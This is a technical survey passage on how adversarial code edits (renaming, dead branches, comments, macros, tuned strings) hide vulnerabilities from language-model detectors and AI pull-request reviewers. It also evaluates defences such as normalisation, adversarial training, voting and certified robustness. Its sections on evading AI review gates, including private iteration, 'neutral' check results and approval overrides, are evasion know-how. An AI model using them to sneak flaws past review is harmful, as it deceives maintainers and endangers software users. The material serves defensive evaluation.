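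### Removing comments and preprocessor lines

Normalisation puts all code into one standard form before it reaches the detector. An edit that the normaliser removes completely leaves the detector's input unchanged, so it can't change the verdict, whichever detector is used and however long the attacker searches. There is no such guarantee for other edits.

The simplest normaliser deletes comments and preprocessor lines. Sun and colleagues tested one on three of their models, and the success rates of the comment, macro and skipped-block attacks fell to zero. Attacks that renamed identifiers or added dead branches worked as well as before.

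How much stripping helps depends on the attacker's access to the target model. With strings tuned on another model, renaming hid 31.09% of GPT-4o's detections and dead branches hid 19.09%. Together they can hide at most about 50%, so stripping would raise GPT-4o's complete resistance from 13% to at least about 50% if it changed no other verdicts. With strings tuned on the target itself, a dead branch alone hid 97.51% of CodeAstra's detections, so CodeAstra's complete resistance would stay below 2.5% even with stripping.

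Stripping does change other verdicts, because 57.0% of the functions contain comments and 12.8% contain preprocessor lines. Sun and colleagues count this as a drawback. Their own figures for code that nobody had attacked suggest it was mostly an improvement:

| Model | Recall, original | Recall, stripped | False-positive rate, original | False-positive rate, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.04% | 33.70% | 16.8% | 18.0% |
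| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.42% | 23.58% | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| CodeAstra | 69.08% | 69.14% | 70.0% | 63.4% |

The gap between recall and the false-positive rate widened for all three models. The false-positive rates come from only 500 functions, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little, but these results show no sign that stripping made the detectors worse.

Removing preprocessor lines during normalisation can discard information that a detector needs. For example, `#define MAX 16` may set the size of a buffer, and a detector that never receives the 16 can't tell whether data copied into the buffer will fit.

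### Standard names

A normaliser can cancel out renaming by numbering local variables in order of first appearance. In `save_tag`, `buf` becomes `v1`, `i` becomes `v2` and `sum` becomes `v3`. Normalising the renamed version shown earlier gives the same text.

Numbering creates a new weakness, though. If an attacker swaps the two declaration lines, `i` becomes `v1`, `sum` becomes `v2` and `buf` becomes `v3`, so moving two lines now also changes 13 name tokens. Declaring an unused variable at the top raises every later number by one. The normaliser therefore has to delete dead code and settle the order of statements before it assigns names. Both steps need the same analysis that makes reordering and opaque predicates difficult to normalise. An attacker who finds one declaration that the normaliser fails to remove can renumber the whole function.

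Names also carry information, and GPT-4o found far fewer flaws in C code when Li, Li and colleagues replaced every name in a file. A defender who standardises names when running the detector but not when training it makes much the same change to every function the detector checks. At least library functions such as `malloc` have to keep their names, since nothing else in the text shows what they do.

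Training the detector on code in the same standard form should reduce this loss. Even a mismatch in layout can lower performance. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that PDBERT, a pre-trained code model, performed about 6.9% worse when the researchers removed line breaks that its training data had kept. Teams that use a closed model through an online service usually can't retrain it to suit their normaliser.

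### Compiling first

A compiler already does much of this work. It translates source code into an intermediate form, a simpler language in which it optimises the program before producing machine code. It discards comments and simple dead code, and turns `for` and `while` loops into the same tests and jumps. The renamed and dead-code versions of `save_tag` would probably come out identical to the original. The reordered version might not, and the version with a helper would match only if the compiler copied the helper back into its caller.

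This works only for code that builds, which rules out most functions in vulnerability datasets. A build also selects one configuration, so code for other platforms never reaches the detector.

Optimisation can also obscure signs of a bug. A C compiler may assume that a program never does anything the language leaves undefined, so it can delete a check that would matter only after an overflow, or rearrange the code around a faulty write. Stopping the compiler before these optimisations preserves more of the original mistake, but fewer variants end up in the same form.

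### Language models as normalisers

A language model can normalise code that doesn't compile. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) reports a test of ten models as normalisers against backdoors, which an attacker plants by poisoning the training data. Each model rewrote 100 poisoned examples per attack. Rewriting disrupted nearly all triggers made of injected code, but even the most effective model disrupted only 48.17% of triggers that were semantics-preserving transformations. That model had 14 billion parameters, and larger ones did worse.

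The experiment didn't cover evasion, but the same difficulty probably applies. Injected code looks out of place, but a model asked to tidy a function has no particular reason to change an ordinary `while` loop. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, agents that rewrote code before analysing it had a similar problem with refactorings.

A language model may also fix the flaw while tidying the code. If it changes `n > 16` to `n > 15` in `save_tag`, the detector will correctly classify the tidied version as safe, but the project will ship the original, which still has the flaw.

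*Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower aim. According to Sun and colleagues, it uses a language model as a judge to purify code in which an attacker has substituted identifiers. This should work best against names that look strange, such as many of the optimised names in Sun and colleagues' attack, and less well against names chosen to fit the surrounding code, as in ALERT. Purifying names does not address attacks that add dead branches or helper functions, and an attacker can also try to mislead the judge, since it is itself a model.

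### Training against the worst edit

Adversarial training changes the detector instead of its input. Ordinary training looks for weights *w* that make the average loss on the training programs small. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, used the *k*-adversary, the attacker who may apply up to *k* edits, to set a harder goal:

minimise over *w* the average, over programs *c* with label *y*, of max *L*(*f*_w(*q*(*c*)), *y*), over *q* in *Q*ₖ,

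where *Q*ₖ contains the adversary's sequences of edits. The inner maximum finds the version of each program on which the current model does worst, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to do better on that version. As the model changes, so does the worst version, so the search has to continue throughout training.

This takes a lot of computation, because every training step includes an attack. Ramakrishnan and colleagues made it practical in two ways. They trained against a single edit at a time (*k* = 1), and they applied their eight transformations in advance, leaving a hole in each program where a name or string would go. During training, they then used gradients only to choose what filled the hole.

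The table gives two networks' F1 scores on one Java dataset, before and after an attack that makes the most damaging single edit. Both networks predict a method's name from its body, one by reading tokens and the other by reading paths through the syntax tree.

| Training | Tokens, clean | Tokens, attacked | Syntax tree, clean | Syntax tree, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.8 | 23.3 | 41.4 | 24.6 |
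| One randomly edited copy of each program added | 38.8 | 27.8 | 42.3 | 23.4 |
| Worst edit, random text in the hole | 40.0 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 |
| Worst edit, text chosen by gradient | 40.7 | 32.0 | 43.6 | 31.6 |

Adding random variants didn't help the syntax-tree network, while training against the worst case helped both networks and slightly raised their scores on clean code. Across all four datasets, scores under attack rose by about 14 points for the token network and 6 for the syntax-tree network. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the syntax-tree network gained less because one edit can alter many paths through a syntax tree at once.

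Training against one edit also gave some protection against attacks that make five. On another Java dataset, a five-edit attack lowered the token network's score from 32.3 to 9.8 after ordinary training, but only from 37.8 to 29.7 after adversarial training. Eight transformations allow 32,768 sequences of five, so the researchers tried only a sample, and a full search might have found sequences that lowered the scores further.

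These attackers did adapt, by running a new gradient search on each trained model. But they chose from the same eight transformations that the models had trained on, and the models were predicting method names, which is a different task from finding flaws.

### Hardening vulnerability detectors

Li and colleagues applied a related idea to vulnerability detection. They argue that ordinary training on variants leaves many examples close to the boundary between "vulnerable" and "safe", where a small change can flip the prediction. Their method, ZigZag, splits the detector into a feature extractor and two classifiers that use the extracted features.

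Both classifiers first learn to label the original programs correctly. ZigZag then holds the features fixed and trains the classifiers to disagree as much as possible on variants that at least one of them gets wrong, while still labelling the originals correctly. Next it holds the classifiers fixed and adjusts the features until the two agree again. Training alternates between these two steps, repeating them eight times for the detector that reads program slices, for example. Features on which two very different classifiers agree should depend less on the details that the edits change.

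The researchers produced variants with eight transformations from a tool called Tigress. They trained on three and tested on all eight, along with the original programs.

| Detector | Missed flaws, before | Missed flaws, after | False alarms, before | False alarms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slices, token sequence | 68.1% | 19.2% | 19.9% | 8.4% |
| Functions, token sequence, convolutional | 49.9% | 29.5% | 41.6% | 21.4% |
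| Functions, token sequence, recurrent | 46.3% | 22.7% | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| Functions, syntax tree, recurrent | 45.9% | 21.1% | 37.7% | 16.8% |

These are large improvements, and most of the slice detector's gain came from the variants. Ordinary training on the same variants cut the share of flaws it missed to about 32%, and ZigZag cut that by roughly another 13 points. Training with ZigZag took 11.5 hours, compared with 4.7 for ordinary training on variants and 2.5 without variants. On unedited programs, the share of missed flaws rose from 9.9% to 10.9% for the slice detector and from 12.0% to 16.5% for the recurrent function-level detector.

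The share of flaws that the hardened slice detector missed was only 2.8 percentage points higher under the five unfamiliar transformations than under the three familiar ones. However, all eight come from one tool, Tigress, whose transformations can each make several changes at once. In an example from Li and colleagues, the transformation that splits a function also turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop, replaces arrays with pointers and replaces named constants with their values. A detector trained on three of the tool's transformations may have learned to ignore incidental changes that all eight make.

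Average rates also understate what an attacker can do by choosing among the edits. Li and colleagues found 19 vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, Wireshark and OpenSSL that at least one transformation hid from the original slice detector. After hardening, 12 of the 19 could still be hidden this way. They didn't test an attacker who searched for new edits against the hardened detector.

### Edits that were missing from training

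A defender can't train on every edit, so it matters whether training on some edits protects against others. Risse and Böhme tested this with a procedure they call Algorithm 1. They applied one of their 11 transformations to the whole training set, trained a model on the result, and tested it on functions edited with the same transformation and with each of the other ten. They repeated this for each transformation, using six models and two datasets. The table gives the average change from a model's score with ordinary training and unedited test code.

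| Training data | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Same edit as in the test | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Different edit from the test | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

Training on the same edit used in testing restored an average of 69.0% of the lost performance on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training on a different edit increased the performance loss by 30.2% and 77.5%, respectively. Risse and Böhme conclude that the models adapt to the specific traces an edit leaves but still rely on features unrelated to the vulnerability.

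The 77.5% figure overstates the increase because it averages the percentage changes of six models, and a model that initially lost little can have a huge percentage change. CoTexT's loss, for instance, rose from 0.6 to 2.0 points. The average loss rose from 4.3 to 5.9 points, or about 37%, and the losses of two of the six models fell slightly.

Some of the extra loss may also come from the experiment's design. The edited functions replaced the originals in the training data, so a model trained on one edit and tested on another met code that both lacked the familiar edit and contained an unfamiliar one. A defender would normally keep the originals as well. The finding that training on one edit gave no general protection against the rest is better supported.

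Models recovered part of their lost performance when Risse and Böhme trained them on a variety of edits, giving each training function a random one from all those not used in the test. Several of the edits resemble each other, such as the different ways of adding comments, so the models may again have trained on something close to the test. The finding still helps to explain why Li and colleagues, who trained on three transformations together, got better results on unfamiliar ones.

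Causal training is meant to stop a model from using superficial features such as variable names. Risse and Böhme describe a method by Rahman and colleagues that seems to work for simple, known edits such as renaming. Its developers didn't test it on edits it hadn't been trained for, so it remains untested on the problem that Algorithm 1 measures.

### Fine-tuning a language model on its own attacks

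Sun and colleagues tested adversarial training on Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it on vulnerable functions, attacked versions of vulnerable functions covering all five edits, and 500 safe functions. They then searched for new strings on the fine-tuned model, so the test covers an attacker who adapts to the defence.

| Edit | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | 42.01% | 0.16% |
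| Skipped block | 99.03% | 0.00% |
| Macro | 65.46% | 16.91% |
| Dead branch | 86.66% | 68.20% |
| Renaming | 43.49% | 89.56% |
| At least one of the five | 99.87% | 96.12% |

Complete resistance rose from 0.13% to 3.88%, while recall on clean code fell from 31.04% to 24.72%. Under attack, the model therefore found about 1% of the vulnerabilities in the test, up from 0.04%.

The increase for renaming is surprising because the training data included renamed functions. In earlier tests on this model, the renaming rate varied across different sets of tuning functions with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so chance in the search is unlikely to explain a rise of 46 points. Without the second search, the defence would probably have looked much more successful.

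The training data may have taught the model a new shortcut. Every function with an adversarial string was labelled "vulnerable", so the model could learn to treat an odd string in a comment or a skipped block as a sign of vulnerability instead of learning to ignore it. That would explain why those two attacks almost stopped working. It could also explain the fall in clean recall, since code without such strings would then look safer. Sun and colleagues instead attribute that fall to the model predicting "vulnerable" too readily on suspicious-looking input, but this doesn't explain why it flagged fewer ordinary vulnerable functions. Adding adversarial strings to safe functions during training, then measuring false alarms on such functions, would help settle this.

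### Voting over random variants

Voting doesn't change the detector. The defender makes several random variants of each function, runs the detector on all of them and takes the most common verdict. A name chosen by the attacker may stop working once the defender changes it, so most variants should get the verdict that the code would have received before the attack.

Sun and colleagues made five variants of each function and randomly renamed up to two identifiers in each. This lowered the success rate of renaming attacks from 43.49% to 34.57% on Llama, from 85.41% to 82.71% on CodeAstra and from 16.27% to 14.63% on StarCoder2. They conclude that optimised names withstand small random changes.

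A simpler explanation is that most variants still contained the attacker's name. Suppose the attacker has changed one of a function's ten names. If each variant renames two of the ten at random, there is a 20% chance that a given variant loses the attacker's name, and about a 6% chance that at least three of five variants do. Renaming nine of the ten would raise the second figure to 99%.

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents ENBECOME, a method that randomly inserts, replaces or deletes characters in 90% of the identifiers in each variant of a function. It makes the same change wherever a name occurs. In defect detection, the average success rate of the attacks tested fell from 42.43% to 9.74%, while accuracy fell by only 0.29%. Accuracy may have fallen so little because part of each name usually remains legible. The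 method needs more computation because the detector must run separately on each variant, and one experiment used 100 variants per function.

Random renaming defends only against renaming attacks. If the attacker has put the harmful text in a comment, every renamed variant contains the same comment, so the detector may give the same wrong verdict each time. Agreement among the variants therefore does not show that the verdict is correct.

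The defender could also send a function to a human reviewer when the predictions disagree, or flag it if any variant looks vulnerable. Both rules make it harder to hide a flaw, but the second can produce many more false positives. If a detector wrongly flagged each variant of a safe function with an independent probability of 3%, checking ten variants would raise the false-positive rate to 26%. Hort and colleagues combined predictions for a function and its variants and found that voting can't make up for what the detector hasn't learned.

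### What a guarantee covers

The measured success rates above depend on which attacks the researchers tried, whereas a guarantee also covers untried attacks, within stated limits.

Building the invariance into the model can guarantee that an edit won't change its output. If a network adds up one vector per statement and ignores position, swapping two statements has no effect, but the network also can't distinguish a length check before a copy from the same check after it. A more useful design would ignore only the swaps that the program's dependencies allow, so its guarantee is only as reliable as the analysis that finds those dependencies. As with a normaliser, its output stays the same under any number of the edits it covers.

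Han and colleagues instead calculate a certified radius for each function, which is the number of identifiers an attacker can change without changing the result of the vote. An idealised case shows how this is possible. Suppose each variant replaces every name completely with an independent probability of 0.9. If an attacker has changed *r* names, the defender overwrites all of them with a probability of 0.9^*r*, and in those cases the attack makes no difference. The attacker can therefore shift the share of votes for the correct verdict by at most

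1 − 0.9^*r*.

If 75% of the variants of the original function get the correct verdict, changing two names can lower this share to 56% at worst, which is still a majority. Changing three could lower it to 48%, so the certified radius is 2. ENBECOME changes characters instead of whole names, so it needs a different calculation, but it also relies on the random edits disrupting the attacker's. In practice the defender estimates the vote share from a limited number of variants, so this kind of certificate holds with high probability, not certainty.

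If the certificate is correct, even an attacker who knows the defence and has the model's weights can't find a successful set of names within the radius. But Han and colleagues report an average radius of 1.63 identifiers, so for some functions the guarantee covers at most one. `save_tag` has three local variables, and renaming all of them would exceed a radius of 2. The guarantee also doesn't cover inserting a dead branch, even if the names stay the same.

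## What the results mean for AI code review

Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which shows a diff, or line-by-line comparison, of the old and new code. The change needs approval before it is merged into the project. Several companies sell AI reviewers that read pull requests. The harm from an evasion depends largely on whether the AI's verdict can allow or stop a merge.

### Advice, approval and blocking

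Most of these reviewers only give advice unless a team changes the settings. GitHub's Copilot leaves comments by default. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can now let it approve pull requests, and its approval counts towards the number that a project requires. CodeRabbit has a similar option, also off by default. Anthropic's *Code Review* and Cursor's *Bugbot* describe reviewers whose findings don't block a merge by default. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* describes a reviewer that posts an ordinary review covering only high-priority issues.

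| Product | Company | What it reviews | Default | What a team can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot code review | GitHub | The pull request, with context from the whole repository | Comments | Approvals that count like a colleague's |
| CodeRabbit | CodeRabbit | Changed files, except those the team excludes | Comments | Blocking, and approvals that count |
| Code Review | Anthropic | The diff, with context from the whole codebase | Comments and a "neutral" check | The team's own script to block on serious findings |
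| Bugbot | Cursor | Changes since its last review | Comments and a "neutral" check if it finds problems | A check that fails while problems remain |
| Codex | OpenAI | The diff | A review | – |

Sun and colleagues write that teams already use language models as gates at scale. These defaults suggest that a team has to opt in to gating, though they don't show how many teams do.

A team may also wrongly believe that requiring an AI review check blocks a merge when the reviewer finds a problem. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* lists "neutral" among the results that satisfy a required check. Anthropic's reviewer and Bugbot return "neutral" both after finding a problem and after an internal error, so code can pass the required check even if the review found a problem or was never completed.

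When an AI reviewer that only advises misses a flaw, the project is about as safe as it was without the AI, provided that people still read the code as carefully as before. Replacing a person's approval with the AI's removes the protection of human review. Suppose the AI misses 60 of 100 flaws and a person would find 15 of those 60. Then 45 flaws get through if the project requires both approvals, and 60 get through if it requires only the AI's.

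The amount of code a reviewer reads also affects whether it can find a flaw. In the helper-function version of `save_tag`, the copying is in one function and the buffer's size is in another, so a diff that includes only one of them doesn't contain the whole flaw. Bugbot may receive the two functions in separate reviews unless the team sets it to read the full diff every time. Copilot normally uses the whole repository, but GitHub says it falls back to a more limited review when the machines it needs are unavailable.

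Some products also check possible flaws before reporting them, which mostly helps reduce false alarms. Anthropic's agents list possible flaws, and a verification step then compares each one with the code's actual behaviour. OpenAI's *FAQ* describes Codex Security, a separate product that scans merged commits and tries to reproduce likely vulnerabilities in an isolated container. Neither step can recover a flaw that the model never flagged. If rewriting the code halves the share of flaws that the model flags, from 80% to 40%, and the tool can reproduce 90% of those, confirmed detections also halve, from 72% to 36%.

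### Deliberate evasion and ordinary refactoring

A contributor who wants to hide a flaw in a project's code can keep rewriting it until a version passes the AI review. Limiting submissions offers little protection, because the contributor can often buy the same product and test versions privately. Price isn't much of an obstacle either. GitHub estimates that a Copilot review uses between $0.05 and $5 of credits, and Anthropic says its reviews average $15 to $25, so 100 attempts would cost between $5 and $2,500. However, the private copy may lack the project's own settings, so a version that passes there could still fail the real review.

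Rewriting may not be the attacker's easiest option. Sun and colleagues start from code that the detector already flags, and they do not study how hard it is to write a new flaw that the detector misses. A detector with 46% recall on unmodified code misses 54 of 100 flaws, so an attacker who can choose the flaw may not need to rewrite anything. Robustness to rewriting matters more when that recall is high or when the attacker needs one particular flaw. Misleading text in a pull request can also influence an AI reviewer, but this is a separate weakness that needs its own defences.

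Developers doing ordinary refactoring aren't searching for a version that gets past the detector, so the average effect of typical edits matters more than the worst case. In tests by Sun and colleagues, random renaming hid 7% to 30% of the flaws that models had detected, depending on the model. At those rates, a detector that finds 46 of 100 flaws would lose 3 to 14 of them. The net loss may be smaller, because refactoring can also expose flaws. But the risk affects even projects that no one is attacking, and their teams have no reason to suspect it.

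Refactoring that accidentally stops a model from detecting a flaw can do particular harm after the model has already reported it. Suppose a developer responds to a warning about `save_tag` by reorganising the code without correcting the length check. CodeRabbit can then close any of its open comments that the new code seems to address, and Anthropic's reviewer does something similar when a team runs it on every update. If the model misses the flaw only because the code was reorganised, the project loses a correct warning. Replaying an input that triggers the flaw would show that it is still there.

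### The arithmetic for 100 vulnerable functions

Multiplying clean recall by complete resistance gives the share of all vulnerable functions that a detector still finds when the attacker can use the most damaging of the tested edits on each one. For GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, the figures from Sun and colleagues give

100 × 0.46 × 0.13 ≈ 6 and 100 × 0.736 × 0.56 ≈ 41.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
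| Found among 100 vulnerable functions, before any edit | 46 | 74 |
| Still found after the most damaging edit | 6 | 41 |
| Wrongly flagged among 100 harmless functions | 36 | 54 |

GPT-5-mini finds almost seven times as many vulnerabilities under attack, but it would be a poor gate for code changes because it is more likely to flag an ordinary harmless function (54%) than a vulnerable one that an attacker has edited (41%).

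The false alarms add up across a pull request. If a harmless pull request changes five functions and the model's errors are independent, the chance that GPT-5-mini flags none of them is

0.456⁵ ≈ 2%.

As a gate, it would therefore block about 98% of harmless pull requests of that size, and GPT-4o would block about 89%. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is probably not true because functions in the same pull request tend to resemble each other, but a team would probably still switch such a gate off.

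A team can reduce false alarms by blocking only on serious findings, and CodeRabbit lets teams set the minimum severity. An attacker could then get a flaw past the check by rewriting the code so that the flaw looks minor, even if the model still reports it. Sun and colleagues asked models for one of two labels, so their results don't cover this case.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tests used single functions. Sun and colleagues also exclude human review and systems that combine a language model with conventional analysis. A current product with a newer model and access to the repository may well find more flaws. But the attack strings came from a different model, so an attack aimed at the product might hide more of them.

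### What other checks add

Adding a second check helps most if it finds the flaws that the first one misses. Two checks that each find 70 of 100 flaws together miss 9 if their errors are independent, and 30 if they miss the same ones. A second language model is a weak choice by this standard, because strings tuned to hide flaws from one model also hid them from others.

Renaming a local variable or adding a comment usually doesn't affect rule-based static analysers such as CodeQL, so they help against some of the easiest edits that mislead language models. However, Cao and colleagues found that natural-looking rewrites could stop CodeQL from raising alerts. A refactoring that sends data along an unusual path might mislead both kinds of tool.

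Vendors increasingly combine language models with static analysers. GitHub's *New public preview features in Copilot code review* (2025) announced that Copilot's reviews would include results from CodeQL and from ESLint, a rule-based checker for JavaScript. This is useful, but if a language model decides which of the analyser's alerts to pass on, code that misleads the model can also cause it to drop those alerts. Letting the analyser block a merge without going through the model avoids this.

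Fuzzers, which run a program on many generated inputs and watch for crashes, don't depend on names or comments. But many choose new inputs based on which branches earlier inputs reached, so restructuring the code can change how long the search takes. Fuzzing is often too slow for reviewing a pull request, and it tends to miss flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a missing permission check.

Ordinary tests reveal a hidden flaw only if one of them triggers it. GitHub's *Resolving a block on your pull request* explains that administrators can block changes that lower test coverage, the share of code that the tests run. But high coverage is weak evidence of safety. For example, a single test with a three-character string runs every line of `save_tag` without overflowing the buffer.

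Human reviewers can ask an author why a change is needed and may reject odd names, but an ordinary-looking refactoring gives them much less to object to. They are also short of time. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that many pull requests are skimmed rather than read closely. It also reports that the share of Anthropic's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted its AI reviewer. These are a vendor's figures about comments, so they don't show how many vulnerabilities the reviewer found or missed.

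GitHub tells users to supplement Copilot's feedback with human review, and OpenAI says Codex Security does not replace static analysis or manual security review. GitHub lets administrators choose which file paths Copilot may approve, so teams can reserve sensitive files for human approval. But a refactoring can move code out of those files, so the rule should also cover changes that remove code from them.

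### What to measure before using a reviewer as a gate

Wu and colleagues surveyed 149 papers and found that studies of vulnerability detection only occasionally measure robustness to refactoring or obfuscation, and rarely test practical matters such as false positives and performance on large codebases. A team that wants to use a model as a gate for code changes will therefore probably have to run its own evaluation.

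An evaluation's main result should be the share of all vulnerable samples that the reviewer still catches when the attacker can choose any of the tested edits, rather than an average over edits. The evaluation should also report false positives at the same settings, on both ordinary harmless pull requests and patched versions of the vulnerable code.

If a gate lets code through after an error or a time-out, the evaluation has to count that as a miss. Files that the tool skips can also get through. Copilot doesn't review dependency lists such as `package.json`, and CodeRabbit can approve a pull request when the team's filters exclude every changed file, unless the team has set a risk limit.

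Repeated runs matter too. If a reviewer catches a flaw in 80% of independent runs and a contributor can request five reviews, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

An evaluation should report how often the verdict changes when a review is repeated, and the team should decide which review counts when two disagree. Cursor has a dry-run mode that makes repeated reviews easier by recording Bugbot's findings without posting them.

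The evaluation should count a variant as an evasion only if it builds, passes the project's tests and still exhibits the flaw on an input known to trigger it. It should also state how many apparent successes failed any of these checks.

The final test should be adaptive. Testers should know the gate's settings and defences, and search for ways past the complete system, including its overrides, within a stated budget. For example, if a team has turned on automatic approvals in CodeRabbit, a pull request's author can by default tell it to approve the request without a completed review of the latest version, though any risk limits still apply. The team can disable this override.

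If an AI reviewer catches all 100 independent attacked samples in a test, the true evasion rate for that kind of attack could still be as high as about 3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to the configuration tested. Copilot and Bugbot both offer several levels of effort, and GitHub chooses the models behind Copilot's reviews, so a team should repeat the evaluation regularly and whenever it changes the settings.
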